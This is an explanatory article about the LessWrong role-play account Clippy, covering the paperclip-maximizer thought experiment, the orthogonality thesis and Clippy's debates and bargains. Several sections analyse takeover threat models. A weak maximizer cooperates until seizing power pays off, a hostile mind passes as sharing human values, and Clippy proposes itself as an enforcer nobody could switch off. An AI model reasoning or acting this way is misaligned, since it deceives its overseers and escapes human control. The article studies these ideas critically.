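# Clippy, the LessWrong account that posed as a paperclip maximizer

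## Who was Clippy, and what idea did the account act out?

Clippy was a pseudonymous account on LessWrong, a web forum about human rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. Its author posted in character as an artificial mind whose only final goal was more paperclips. The act seems to have begun in 2009, was most active in 2010 and 2011, and was still going in about 2013. Clippy joined many kinds of discussion, made a paperclip contract with a user called Kevin, and looked for a room and a job. Readers disagreed about whether it was more than a troll.

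The joke depended on a thought experiment that the forum's regulars knew well. To a reader who doesn't know it, the account looks like someone who is oddly fond of paperclips.

### The paperclip maximizer

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent that ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. It takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, which is the average over the futures that might follow, weighted by their probability. Given a choice between a thriving human civilization with a billion paperclips and a dead planet with a billion and one, it would pick the dead planet. It would do so without ill will, because its ranking gives no weight to people.

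Words like "evil" fit a paperclip maximizer badly because human norms never applied to it. On his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this point about the word "psychopath", which implies a departure from those norms.

Such an agent would be dangerous because of what else it would want in order to make paperclips. An agent wants a terminal value for its own sake and an instrumental value because it helps to get something else. Paperclips are the maximizer's only terminal value, but wire, energy, money and factories have instrumental value to it. So does nearly any matter it could use, including the matter that humans need or consist of. In the best-known line on the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

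The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* opens with that line and also describes the usual sequence of events. A machine of roughly human ability might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start making them. It would also try to improve its own intelligence, because a smarter machine gets more paperclips, though it would not value intelligence for its own sake. Each improvement would make it better at improving itself further. If that loop runs fast enough, the result is an "intelligence explosion", which the forum's slang calls FOOM, and the machine ends up far above human level. It then converts the whole earth, "and then increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories.

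Even a machine intelligent enough to see that turning the universe into paperclips is silly would keep its goal. It would judge dropping the goal only by the effect on the number of paperclips, and there would be fewer of them.

The story depends heavily on the intelligence explosion, so a reader who doubts that machines could improve themselves so quickly will doubt the ending too. The LessWrong Wiki suggests that in a society that already runs largely on AI, the first borderline general intelligence might instead take over the rest through some fairly narrow trick. It gives no example of such a trick, so it does little to show that other routes exist.

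The wiki credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky made much the same point in a 2008 book chapter, which is also the source of the line about atoms. In his example, a machine is given the task of increasing the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and it might end up tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This shows how a well-meant goal can go wrong when the measure stops matching what it was supposed to measure. Paperclips were never a measure of anything, and hardly anyone would build a machine to maximize them or has feelings about them. That makes it easier to follow the logic without being distracted by whether the goal is worthy, as people would be if the machine were curing cancer.

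### Intelligence and goals

The thought experiment rests on a more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a chart. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, the thesis says that a mind could in principle sit almost anywhere on the chart. It could, for example, be vastly intelligent and have making paperclips as its final goal.

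How plausible this thesis sounds depends a good deal on what "intelligence" means. The LessWrong Wiki uses the word to mean "optimization power", an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. With that definition, the thesis is fairly easy to accept, since being good at achieving goals doesn't obviously determine which goals to pursue. Someone who thinks intelligence includes wisdom, or an understanding of what is worth doing, will find the thesis much harder to accept.

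Philosophers disagreed about this long before computers. David Hume held that reason serves our desires and does not supply them. Immanuel Kant held that reason by itself binds any rational being to the moral law. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a LessWrong summary of Chalmers' paper on machine intelligence, notes that most plans for giving an AI good values assume, as Hume did, that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right, those plans get harder, presumably because a sufficiently intelligent machine would reason its way out of the values its builders gave it. But a Kantian could hope that the machine would reason its way to decent values. A Kantian would also have to say that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is unstable or even impossible, so Clippy's persona presupposes Hume's view.

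The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't imply that real machines are likely to have goals as strange as making paperclips, or that a machine with such a goal would achieve it. The LessWrong Wiki draws a much bolder conclusion, that a general AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent would be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. That conclusion also depends on the argument about resources and self-improvement, and on some reason to think that nobody could stop the machine in time.

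Writers on the subject usually trace the name "orthogonality thesis" to Bostrom's later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If they are right, Clippy's busiest years came before the name. The forum already had the idea, as the summary of Chalmers shows, and people's arguments with Clippy in 2010 and 2011 were often about it.

### The account and its posts

People on the forum were using the name "Clippy" for an imaginary paperclip maximizer around the time the account appeared. In the thread under Kaj Sotala's *A Less Wrong singularity article* (2009), which was active in late November that year, one commenter asked readers to suppose a slightly insane paperclipper called Clippy, and used the example to argue about what "should" means when an agent has no interest in morality. The account may have taken its name from such discussions, or the reverse, but they appeared too close together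 to tell.

Clippy published a cryptographic key on its LessWrong wiki page, *User:Clippy*, for signing messages that handed out "positive and negative Clippy points". The key's timestamp gives a firmer date, 27 April 2011, so the author was still putting real effort into the props then.

Nearly everything Clippy wrote was a comment under somebody else's post. It started only six threads of its own:

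- In *Help me transition to human society!*, Clippy asked for a cheap place to live and a job for its humanoid robot.
- In *Update on my efforts to integrate into human society*, it reported that two users had written privately to discuss arrangements.
- A post on Bitcoin explained that humans seem to disapprove of literally making money, and that Clippy had now found a legal way to do it with spare computing time.
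- A puzzle in decision theory starred "Clipmega", a being that must decide whether to reveal useful information to humans.
- A proposal about signaling began from the effort that humans waste on convincing each other of their good qualities, which they have every reason to fake.
- A two-sentence post announced that "this internet" would not load and asked if anyone knew what had happened.

### The character

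Clippy played a paperclip maximizer that had not yet won, unlike the machine in the thought experiment. When asked how intelligent it was, Clippy said it was not intelligent enough to FOOM but was clearly far more intelligent than humans, because it put a much larger share of its resources into making paperclips. This places the character at the first stage of the usual sequence, where a maximizer of roughly human ability has to earn money and get along with people. That stage suits a forum persona, since a superintelligence would have no reason to post comments, while a weak maximizer with no factory of its own has good reason to be polite.

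In Clippy's backstory, humans built it because they wanted more paperclips. It was a metal-based machine that used a robot to interact with the physical world, and the robot could pass for human if nobody looked too closely. Clippy had replaced all the robot's essential metal parts with substitutes, implying that it had turned the metal into paperclips. Clippy and others of its kind spoke CLIP ("CLippy Interface Protocol"), which Clippy considered superior to human languages.

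Clippy defined a paperclip as a metal wire with three inward bends that can hold several standard sheets of paper together at an edge without damaging them. Anything too small or too weak to do this does not count. This rule closes a loophole, because an agent that counted any clip-shaped object could raise its score by making the objects smaller and smaller, until they could not hold paper at all.

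Finished paperclips went to the "safe zone", where nothing could unbend or "entropize" them. Clippy revealed little about where this was. In one exchange in *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, the forum's running list of what the account wrote, Clippy said in mock Singaporean English that it didn't like Singapore, which was "currently close to the safe zone loh".

The most familiar running joke was the verdict. People who bought paperclips were good humans, and so were people who answered Clippy's comments respectfully instead of voting them down. Once, Clippy raised the distinction between good and bad humans, and a user suggested another one, between humans who create paperclips and humans who don't. "I thought I just said that," Clippy replied. Another user wondered if there couldn't be good humans who made no paperclips and merely destroyed staples and "antipaperclips". Clippy's answer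 was that destroying antipaperclips is creating paperclips. (An antipaperclip, it told a third user, is anything that isn't a paperclip or that works against them, such as a paperclip that someone has used to short-circuit a paperclip factory.)

The verdicts fit Clippy's goal, which concerned the total number of paperclips in the universe, whoever made or owned them. The LessWrong Wiki instead describes a machine that maximizes the paperclips "in its collection". Such a machine would want to acquire a stranger's box of paperclips. For Clippy, the box already counted toward the total, and thanking the stranger was an easy way to encourage more of the same.

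Clippy also played the part through its choice of words. It wrote "this internet website" and "internet email address", gave prices in "USD", and referred to other posters database-style, as "User:Kevin". It put "so-called" in front of slang. It accused readers of secretly believing that it was a human in a "maternal genetic progenitor's subterranean indoor facility", meaning his mother's basement. One reader replied that "mother's basement" would do, and that such phrasing might even count against Clippy, because robots talk that way in films and a human imitating a robot would therefore do the same.

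Clippy also had rules for its own name, though it claimed not to care much about such things. The capitalized "Clippy" referred to the account, while a lower-case "clippy" was any paperclip maximizer, with the plural "clippys". When Clippy recommended the lower-case terms "clippy" and "staply" for paperclip and staple maximizers, the user wedrifid answered that this seemed to break the ordinary conventions of English, and that he treated it like any other mistake in capitalization.

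### The borrowed name

Outside the forum, most people who know the name know it from Microsoft Office, which once included an animated paper clip that popped up to offer help. Sinofsky and Chen (2019), in *Clippy*, recall its catchphrase, "It looks like you're writing a letter", and give its official name as ClippIt. Users renamed it Clippy, according to Mental Floss' *The Tragic Life of Clippy, the World's Most Hated Virtual Assistant*. *Intelligent Failures*, a Microsoft Research publication about Clippy memes, dates its time in Office to 1996–2006 and describes it as often hated in those years and a pop-culture icon afterwards.

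By the time the LessWrong account appeared, the name already suggested a paper clip with a mind of its own that kept interrupting people. The account played on this at first. One early reader advised it to drop the Microsoft material and stick to "ethical subtleties and hints about scrap metal". The later comments are full of references to scrap metal.

### Who wrote it

Clippy never revealed who was behind the account. It denied being a human or a joke. As for whether it could be a human who sincerely believed himself or herself to be a clippy, it answered "Not with probability above epsilon", where epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. These answers are part of the act and are no evidence about the author either way. The LessWrong Wiki says the account "plays the role" of a paperclip maximizer, but does not name the author.

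Clippy held others to a higher standard. When another user claimed to be a dedicated paperclipper, Clippy answered "Prove it" and said people had no reason to believe someone who had merely opened an account and made the claim.

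## How did Clippy argue for a mind with alien values, and was the portrayal sound?

Clippy's arguments about values mostly arose in threads on other subjects. They can show whether the position stays consistent when people challenge it, but because a human wrote every line, they can't show that a mind with the goal of maximizing paperclips could exist, or how it would behave.

### Sex and half-copies

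In February 2010, Clippy asked which pronouns to use for other posters. It had considered "they" for everyone, because the word implies more than one copy of each person. Clippy wanted more copies of itself and assumed that people did too. A user explained that people are more likely to want half-copies of themselves that are also half-copies of someone they are fond of.

Clippy doubted this, arguing that most humans in history knew nothing about DNA and so can't have been aiming at half-copies. It said they "just felt paperclippy during sexual intercourse" and felt the same when looking after the resulting children. One objection was that people have always noticed that children resemble their parents, and that many want children quite apart from wanting sex. Clippy accepted that people wanted children but denied that they thought of them as copies. It said that it too shared features with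 paperclips, such as bendy metal wire, but didn't see them as part-copies of itself.

The general version, stated later in the thread, is that a desire can serve to make X happen without being a desire for X. Natural selection favored people whose desires led to offspring, but it didn't give them the goal of dominating the gene pool.

One user objected that, by this logic, winning wasn't one of Deep Blue's goals, because the chess computer scored positions by things like castling and the mobility of its pieces. The same logic would seem to imply that a child doesn't really want a doughnut, since stimulating a few nerves would have much the same effect. The reply was that the child wants to eat the doughnut, and still wants to when sweetener replaces the sugar, just as people still want sex when they use contraception. Somebody then pointed out that millions of people go to fertility clinics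 and apparently do want to procreate.

The doughnut reply seems right. We can find out what a desire is for by separating two things that normally go together and seeing which one the person still pursues. By that test, some people want sex, some want babies, and many want both. Deep Blue is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because a chess program also treats checkmate as the best possible result, and the points for castling are only a rough guide to reaching checkmate.

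This supports the orthogonality thesis in one respect. Evolution selected for one thing and produced minds that want others, so a builder's purpose doesn't automatically become the goal of what it builds. But this doesn't show that every goal is possible. Human desires still cluster around food, safety, company and children, which is very different from caring only about paperclips.

Clippy also asked why humans didn't change themselves so that their copies had to share their values. A user answered that nobody knows how, and that people like some changes in their values, especially those they call "personal growth".

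### Which paperclips count?

A month later, Clippy had learned some of the history of the paperclip, and a user called h-H had confronted it with designs that don't have the standard shape. This raised a problem for Clippy's own values, because if those designs were paperclips too, it was unclear exactly what Clippy was supposed to make.

Clippy said it was repairing the problem by finding the part of its makeup where changes would reduce its utility most on average, with likelier changes weighted more heavily, and resisting changes to that part most strongly. When a new case was too hard to evaluate and its usual rules of thumb conflicted, it said, it changed its valuations as little as possible by extrapolating from the shortest function that could have produced them. Clippy described this more loosely as deciding what was "really important to me" and following the spirit of its current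 values, and asked, "Do humans do something different?"

Many humans would say they don't, which is a problem for the portrayal. An agent with an exact formula for counting paperclips would apply it to the old designs and have nothing to agonize over. Clippy's crisis makes sense only if its builders gave it a loose concept, or a set of examples, and left the borderline cases open. That could easily happen with a real machine, but such a machine would differ from the one in the thought experiment.

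A user suggested that Clippy might really value a broader "clippyness", defined as "elaborately structured metal that preserves the ordered collation of valuable information". If "metal" covers any atom with more than one proton, a human brain with a good memory might have more clippyness than any paperclip. Clippy might then end up with a plan for the universe that humans could support.

Clippy called the reasoning bizarre and noted that helium has two protons and isn't metallic. It then used the same kind of argument on humans. It said that they want to dominate nature through reproduction and technology, often sacrificing their own survival, and should therefore regard transforming the universe into something of their own design, namely standard paperclips, as the pinnacle of humanness. Clippy asked whether that sounded convincing. The user said no, and complained that Clippy had asked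 nothing about the user's preferences and had leapt from specious assumptions to a narrow version of its own goals. Clippy replied that the same was true of the argument about clippyness.

This is probably Clippy's best argument. It is easy to describe someone else's values so abstractly that they include yours, but the other party has no reason to accept the description. The user's larger question was whether minds converge on some universal good as they become more advanced. The user thought it incautious to build AI on that hope but wasn't certain that it was false "in the limit". Clippy's reversal removes one quick argument for convergence but doesn't settle the question.

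In April a user called Rain asked whether a hundred paperclips that last a century are better than one that lasts 100,000 years, and whether one clip the size of a planet is better than a planet's mass of tiny ones. Clippy called such trade-offs "the story of my existence", but found most of the questions irrelevant in practice. It cared about the number of clips, and said that clips in the safe zone would last more or less forever.

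Paper bothered Clippy more. In March, it had said that the universe could do without paper as long as some instrument could test whether a clip would hold paper. Now it couldn't think of any simple rule that called for more paperclips but never for using them. It was beginning to think that some of the universe should be paper, and found this "quite a repugnant conclusion".

Another user later asked whether Clippy was maximizing the density of paperclips, the total number that would ever exist, or that number multiplied by how long they lasted. The user added that in an infinite universe, none of these is guaranteed to have a definite value. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, but it shows that even a goal as silly as "more paperclips" takes a lot of work to specify.

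### Killing, regret and false readings

Clippy was most convincing when it was brief. When a user asked what stopped it from murdering somebody it disliked, Clippy answered that the person might still have potential for improving paperclip production. It asked how it would feel if it later learned that the victim had been planning to make paperclips. The user suspected that, for a maximizer, discovering that it had made fewer paperclips was no different from regret. Clippy replied by describing a procedure. It would review the reasoning that had led to the killing and adjust its heuristics, provided that the adjustment didn't sacrifice a disproportionate number of paperclips.

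Clippy applied the same standard to itself. It told the user with the clippyness theory that it was not a paperclip, and that once it had converted all other available matter and energy, it would have a "proud duty" to start on itself. It would shut off its own sentience at whatever point gave the most clips. Apart from the pride, this is what the theory predicts. Clippy values its survival only as a means of making paperclips, and at the end its survival no longer serves that purpose.

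Clippy was less convincing on wireheading, which means tampering with one's own sensors so that they report false success. A machine that wants a high reading on its paperclip counter could tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips. Clippy claimed that paperclip maximizers are robust against this because they discount any reading that they have forced away from the true state of the world. The user private_messaging raised the hard parts by asking how they define the true state and how they tell which actions move a reading away from it. An agent that already cares about paperclips in the world will protect its counter, but one that its builders trained to care about the counter has no reason to discount false readings.

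### Emotion words

In July 2010 the discussion turned to Clippy's emotions. *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism* (Kevin, 2010) linked to an interview with Yudkowsky, and its full title also promised a way to prevent the universe from being turned into paper clips. Clippy complained that such "trollish" titles only inflame "our base emotions". The user Tenek asked if Clippy would trade those emotions for a paperclip. Clippy was tempted, but didn't want to become "some horrible robot that doesn't truly care about paperclips".

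Yudkowsky replied, "I think you just blew your pretense." He said a paperclip maximizer is a device that outputs whichever action leads to the most expected paperclips, with no inner self that wants things. A universe with lots of paperclips and nothing sentient would perfectly meet its goal.

Clippy answered that it used words like "worry" for the nearest equivalents in its own thinking. To "worry about X" meant devoting a non-trivial amount of thought to actions that would alter X. It worried about a future self that didn't value paperclips, because there would then be fewer of them. Clippy also asked whether Yudkowsky wasn't "just as much a ghostless device". Another reader replied that everything is a ghostless device, and that humans do experience happiness.

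The translation works well for "worry", tolerably for "care", and badly for being offended by a headline. In Kevin's thread, cousin_it defended Clippy by arguing that an AI that has to deal with humans may benefit from displaying human weaknesses, so Clippy had been "acting very smartly so far". That could be true of a real maximizer, but it could also excuse any slip the author made, since every lapse into human psychology can be explained as deliberate imitation.

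Tenek's offer raised a better problem. Tenek argued that an agent that weighs both paperclips and emotions differs from a pure paperclip maximizer only when it chooses fewer paperclips, so Clippy should give up the emotions. But Clippy had understood the offer as one paperclip in return for caring less about paperclips from then on. It refused because all its later actions would then give paperclips too little priority.

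That is the right answer on those terms. Elsewhere in the thread, Wei Dai imagined a powerful being offering a benevolent AI a great deal of what it values if it became a paperclip maximizer, and thought the AI should accept. By the same reasoning, Clippy should agree to stop caring about paperclips if someone offers it enough of them, because a maximizer protects its goal only when doing so gets more paperclips, as it usually does.

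People also challenged Clippy's claim to be an AI. One user argued that humans had plenty of experience with humans pretending to be things, and none with AIs that could hold such a conversation. Clippy asked how anyone would know, since organizations keep such projects secret, and cited its contract with Kevin as evidence. The user conceded that spending significant sums on far more paperclips than any human needs would be pretty strong evidence of a genuine paperclip maximizer, though possibly a human one with a brain lesion.

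### Would a real maximizer act like this?

Like Yudkowsky, another user found the character too human, and thought Yudkowsky would have written it with a psychology less like the average person's. That is probably true, though a persona that only output actions would have been dull to talk to.

A sharper criticism was that Clippy, given its goal, should stop presenting itself as a paperclip maximizer. Someone replied that it could run a second account that passed for human, and the critic agreed that this was far better because Clippy could then test which approach produced more paperclips. Perhaps its builders had restricted it to honest communication, but it is hard to see why anyone who installed that safeguard would then tell the machine to maximize paperclips.

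Clippy's author understood that a mind with alien values could pretend to share human ones. When another user said they were no threat to human values, despite what their username might suggest, Clippy asked if they wouldn't say that even if it were false. In about 2013, in a thread on democracy in a world of emulated minds, Clippy suggested waiting until the beings in question had demonstrably assimilated everyone else's values. It then explained that this could fail because a being might learn to pass for a typical member of the population while running a hostile program that nobody could inspect.

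Other readers objected that the act made coexistence look too easy. One found it weird that people pretended Clippy was harmless and cute. This reader argued that Clippy, taken at face value, was an AI of roughly human level that could FOOM (rapidly make itself far more intelligent) at any minute, and that the sensible response was to turn it off rather than bargain with it. Clippy tended to treat this kind of distrust as bigotry. When a user described a paperclip maximizer as something that kills everyone, Clippy praised the user's understanding of its kind but called the part about destroying humans an "OFFENSIVE belief that borders on racism".

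In *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong thread, a user considered what Clippy's praise was worth when its terminal values were inconsistent with the user's continued existence. A user, apparently Kevin, replied hopefully that humans would probably fill the universe with computing hardware that simulated happy descendants, and Clippy would fill it with hardware that simulated paperclips, so each side could commit to giving the other a percentage. The objection was that Clippy was unlikely to be content with simulated clips, and that hardware which has to compute is probably a less efficient material for making real ones. In another thread, Clippy suggested that humans could live on in virtual form, but the infrastructure to run them would also use up matter that could have been paperclips.

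### Could it compete?

In one of Phil Goetz's threads, a commenter called the paperclipper a straw man. The commenter argued that paperclipping is an evolutionary dead end, because an agent that spends its resources on paperclips will lose to rivals that spend theirs on growth. In the commenter's view, a paperclipper could win only as a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single agency that has no rivals and makes the decisions for the whole world. Among many agents trying to agree on ethics, one badly designed paperclipper would have little influence.

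Clippy answered that it hadn't evolved, since an intelligent being had designed it. Other users pointed out that people who worry about paperclippers already have a singleton in mind. A competent maximizer would build battle cruisers too, rather than "make paperclips while everyone else is making Battle Cruisers", and would behave much like an agent that wants only power until it no longer needed more. The critic asked if it would ever stop expanding and make some paperclips. The reply was that it would do whatever was likely to produce more of them. If it stopped after converting the solar system, it might lose to somebody else in a thousand years, but that would be little comfort to humans.

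The critic was right that a paperclipper is a poor reason to dismiss agreement on values among agents who have to live with each other. The example still works as a warning about one AI getting far ahead of everyone else, but that warning depends on whether any AI could get that far ahead.

### Symmetry, and when to trade

When Clippy asked the forum for help finding a room and a job, someone wanted to know why they should help a project that seemed to end with the earth turned into paperclips. Clippy answered "Symmetry," and argued that if you refuse to help intelligent beings whose values differ from yours, such beings will find it equally unappealing to help you, and you will lose the support of any agent even slightly unlike yourself.

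This argument has some merit. Agents who reason alike can do better by helping each other than by all refusing, and Clippy needed help at the time. But the argument assumes that the other side's help depends on yours, and that the other side will keep needing you.

An invented example shows how much the second assumption matters. A paperclip maximizer can work for a factory owner and earn 10,000 paperclips, or it can try to seize the factory. It gets a million if the seizure succeeds and none if it fails, because the owner would then switch it off. Seizure is the better choice once its chance of success is above 1%, because 1% of a million is 10,000. While the maximizer is weak and its chance is 0.1%, seizure is worth 1,000 expected paperclips, so it works hard and is pleasant to everyone. When its chance later rises to 90%, seizure is worth 900,000, so it takes the factory, even though its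 goal hasn't changed.

A whole planet would be worth so much to a paperclip maximizer that even a tiny chance of getting it would outweigh any wage. A weak maximizer would therefore keep its job mainly because waiting and growing stronger improved its odds.

Clippy's case for being a safe roommate closely fits the weak agent. It argued that it had no reason to jeopardize relations with the few humans willing to take it in. It also said that it cared about the long-term number of paperclips, so wrecking valuable resources for a trivial number would be a waste. Even if Clippy was sincere, a host could not tell from this argument or its other comments what it would do once it no longer needed a room. The host would have to guess whether to help, and would make the same guess whether or not Clippy was going to return the favor, so a stronger Clippy would have no reason to return it.

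## What bargains did Clippy offer, and did real money change hands?

Clippy's largest bargain was a contract to pay about $50,000 for paperclips that the user Kevin would deliver some 50 years later. The money was to go to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI probably received $1,000 in Clippy's name.

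### The contract with Kevin

Kevin at first thought it reckless to bargain with Clippy. He later recalled calling it ridiculous that people played along nicely with a paperclip maximizer that would prefer to turn them all into paperclips. But he had also said that a gesture as friendly to humans as giving him $50,000, in return for 10²⁰ kg of paperclips in 50 years, would change his mind. He and Clippy agreed to a contract on those terms, with the money due within two years.

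Kevin owed 10²⁰ kg of paperclips, roughly one sixty-thousandth of the Earth's mass, or 10²³ clips at a gram each. The world's steel mills make about two billion tonnes a year and would need some 50 million years to supply the metal. The price was 5×10⁻¹⁶ dollars per kilogram, or two trillion tonnes to the dollar.

For Clippy this was a reasonable purchase. If paperclips cost a cent each, $50,000 buys five million of them. Kevin's promise was worth more than that in expected paperclips as long as his chance of delivering was above 5×10⁻¹⁷, or one in 20 quadrillion. But an agent that values every extra paperclip equally would agree to almost anything if someone promised it enough of them. A real maximizer would also have to consider whether the money could produce more paperclips elsewhere, for instance by paying for improvements to itself.

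Other users took an interest in delivery. One suggested that Clippy ask what provision Kevin had made in case he died first. Another recorded the promise on PredictionBook, a site for keeping track of forecasts. A later reply, apparently from about ten years on, remarked that a fifth of the time had gone and asked if Kevin had made the first 10⁴ kg. (That is a fifth of the exponent and almost none of the paperclips.)

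In February 2011, Kevin said he had truly changed his mind. He argued that paperclip maximizers must be so rare in the multiverse that Clippy, with 10²⁰ kg of paperclips, would probably be one of the most successful. He also thought that at Clippy's current rate of progress, humans would be far more powerful than Clippy in 50 years. The second reason is better, since the main danger in trading with a maximizer is that it may become more powerful than its partners. But a forecast of Clippy's strength gives no reason to trust Clippy. Kevin needed less trust because Clippy had agreed to pay first.

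### A hundred Earths for $2,000

In a thread about games, Clippy boasted that it was on track to receive "a sub-planet's mass worth of paperclips from a human". When told it could be getting a whole planet's worth, it offered to pay $2,000 within a month for 6×10²⁶ kg of paperclips delivered within 20 years. That mass is a hundred times the Earth's, and the price per kilogram is about one 150-millionth of Kevin's.

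One reply was "No" and another was "Yes". When somebody assumed Clippy was joking, it answered, "I don't joke about serious issues like paperclips." Kevin said that for a much larger order he would probably want a later delivery date or at least ten times as much money. Clippy then asked to buy only the specification of his technique for finding and collecting the metal, and offered to do the physical work itself. This offer was shrewder because it would have shown whether Kevin had a technique.

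A critic soon objected that the user who had said yes obviously had no intention of delivering, and that it was wrong to take easy money by lying to a sentient entity. The user replied that technology would skyrocket in less than 20 years, and that if this was lying, SIAI should give back the money it had got through Kevin's deception of Clippy.

Kevin accepted that both of them sincerely intended to make the paperclips. But he argued that a commitment means something only if keeping it is realistic, and he asked if the user really saw a better than 50% chance of making 10²⁶ kg of paperclips in 20 years. He added that anyone who promised Clippy a hundred Earths was negotiating with all humanity's future resources, and that accepting such terms was negligent. The user conceded the point and withdrew, leaving Clippy to Kevin.

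Kevin's test seems about right, since a promise misleads if the person making it expects to break it. His own promise was therefore honest only if he thought he would probably be able to turn 10²⁰ kg of metal into paperclips within 50 years. Many people on the forum expected superintelligent machines in their lifetimes, so he may have believed this.

### Did anyone pay?

One reader assumed that Clippy's dollars were like the gold pieces that characters acquire in Dungeons & Dragons. Another replied that Clippy had apparently already paid SIAI $1,000 in real money.

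Clippy claimed that the $1,000 had been almost all its money and that it had earned it through contract jobs on the internet. Kevin had since told it that it could make $100 an hour if it learned the programming language Python and the web framework Django. At that rate, it could have earned the rest in about 12 weeks of full-time work.

Clippy said the remaining debt was $48,677.50, so the $1,000 had reduced it by $1,322.50. That is exactly $1,000 × 1.15², which suggests that money paid two years early earned credit at 15% a year. Whoever ran the account had thought about the terms, but a careful role-player would do that whether or not anyone paid.

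Clippy told doubters to ask Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, whether a clippy had given the money. A false claim would have been risky, because people at SIAI read the forum and could easily have denied it. Kevin confirmed the payment, but he was a party to the contract and so not a neutral witness. Another user remembered hearing the same from people at SIAI but admitted that they might all be part of a hoax.

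The main suspicion was that Clippy was an SIAI sock puppet, which would make the donation "cash going round in the laundry". The user who said this saw no real evidence that money had changed hands and thought it was a publicity stunt. Kevin replied that somebody who claimed to know the truth had told him that Clippy had no SIAI email address. The skeptic pointed out that this was weak evidence, since anyone running such a ruse would use a different address. Another user thought that SIAI's staff would have portrayed a paperclip maximizer better.

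SIAI's announcement of its 2011 matching fund lists "Clippy" among the backers. This is better evidence that money changed hands than anything in the threads, because an organization has little reason to thank a backer who gave nothing. The announcement doesn't establish how much Clippy gave or whether this was the same $1,000, and an insider could have put up the money as a stunt. The simplest explanation, though, is that somebody who liked both the joke and the charity made a real donation. Kevin still put the total at $1,000 in February 2011, and there is no sign that Clippy ever paid the full $50,000.

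### What a payment would prove

Clippy cited the contract as evidence that it was an AI. It asked the doubting user what "likelihood ratio" they gave to its agreement to pay $50,000 for paperclips half a century later.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a reader starts with odds of a million to one that Clippy is a human playing a part rather than an AI that wants paperclips. If the AI would certainly pay and only one role-player in a hundred would, the ratio is 100 to one in favor of the AI. After the payment, the odds are still 10,000 to one in favor of the role-player.

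Even a ratio of 100 may be too high, because the money went to SIAI. A forum regular who already planned to give SIAI $1,000 could have donated it in Clippy's name and made the joke at no extra cost. A payment to a paperclip factory would have been harder to explain that way.

A human who sincerely wanted paperclips would be about as likely to pay as an AI that did, so the payment is little evidence of whether Clippy was a human or an AI. At most, it would show that Clippy sincerely wanted paperclips.

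Another skeptic said that talk is easy, that the money would probably never arrive, and that Kevin could be lying if he reported that it had. Clippy answered that someone who expected no payment would have to change their mind all the more if one were confirmed. That is correct if the skeptic expected no payment because they thought Clippy was a fake. But the skeptic would see only a report of a payment, which a hoaxer can produce far more easily than a payment.

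### The enforcer

In the earliest of its six threads, on signaling, Clippy proposed a general solution to the problem of cheap talk. It argued that the arms race between honest people and fakers continues until an extra unit of honest signaling is no more convincing than an extra unit of dishonest signaling. Laws and gossip help only a little, it said, because the humans who enforce the laws and spread the gossip are in the same arms race.

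As a remedy, Clippy proposed a central enforcer with a database of each person's name, the cooperation rule they had committed to, and the punishment for breaking it. People would carry cryptographic signatures so that strangers could check each other's commitments when they met. The enforcer had to be impossible to stop, and non-human so that human values couldn't sway it. Clippy offered to do the job for all users, for a total fee equal to whatever it still owed Kevin. In effect, the forum would have paid SIAI, Kevin would have owed the paperclips, and Clippy would have had power over everyone.

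Under the cooperative rule that Clippy recommended, I cooperate if and only if you would match my choice. A critic wrote this as P ⇔ (Q ⇔ P), where P means that I cooperate and Q that you do. That formula is logically equivalent to Q, so it leaves open whether I cooperate. Clippy admitted that it had been imprecise, and the two arrived at a better version, in which I cooperate if and only if I *expect* that you will cooperate if and only if you expect me to. This version doesn't reduce to Q, because expecting something doesn't make it true.

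The stronger objection was about power, since the proposal called for an enforcer that nobody could switch off. One user called the plan absurd because humans had no reliable way to predict what Clippy would do once it was in charge, so it would be irrational for Clippy not to betray them. To fix this, Clippy would have to prove to them how its source code worked without letting them modify the code and run it for their own ends, and the user couldn't think of a way to do that. Clippy complained that many people opposed the idea even if that problem could be solved.

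### Bitcoin and smaller deals

In the Bitcoin post, Clippy faced a more practical obstacle, since an AI can't easily open a bank account. It liked the new currency because no financial institution would ask for its "SSN" (Social Security number). It had also noticed that Wikipedia credited the idea of such a currency to a Wei Dai, and wondered if this was the LessWrong user of that name. It was, and Clippy asked Wei Dai to change Bitcoin's rules to help it.

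Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011) dates the reply to 25 February 2011. Wei Dai had only described a similar idea, which Bitcoin's creator reinvented independently, and Wei Dai had no power over the rules. The thread had persuaded Wei Dai to buy a graphics card and start mining (earning new coins by solving computational puzzles). The card seemed likely to at least pay for itself. Wei Dai warned readers that few cryptographers had analyzed the protocol's security.

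Another user in the thread estimated that a bitcoin was worth $25, based on a 0.05% chance that it would one day be worth $5,000. Wei Dai replied that anyone who believed this should simply buy bitcoins, which then cost less than $2. The estimate was off by a factor of ten, since 0.05% of $5,000 is $2.50, but even that was above the price. Bitcoin passed $10,000 in 2017.

In a later thread, *Less Wrong used to like Bitcoin before it was cool*, the user betterthanwell recalled Clippy's observation that Bitcoin makes it easier for software agents to earn money and get humans to do jobs for them, and asked, "If Clippy is right, is it a problem?"

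Wei Dai had also asked how anyone could know that Clippy wouldn't turn them all into paperclips once it had enough power. Clippy said it wouldn't. When asked why not, it answered, "Oh, I didn't mean I'd refuse if someone asked."

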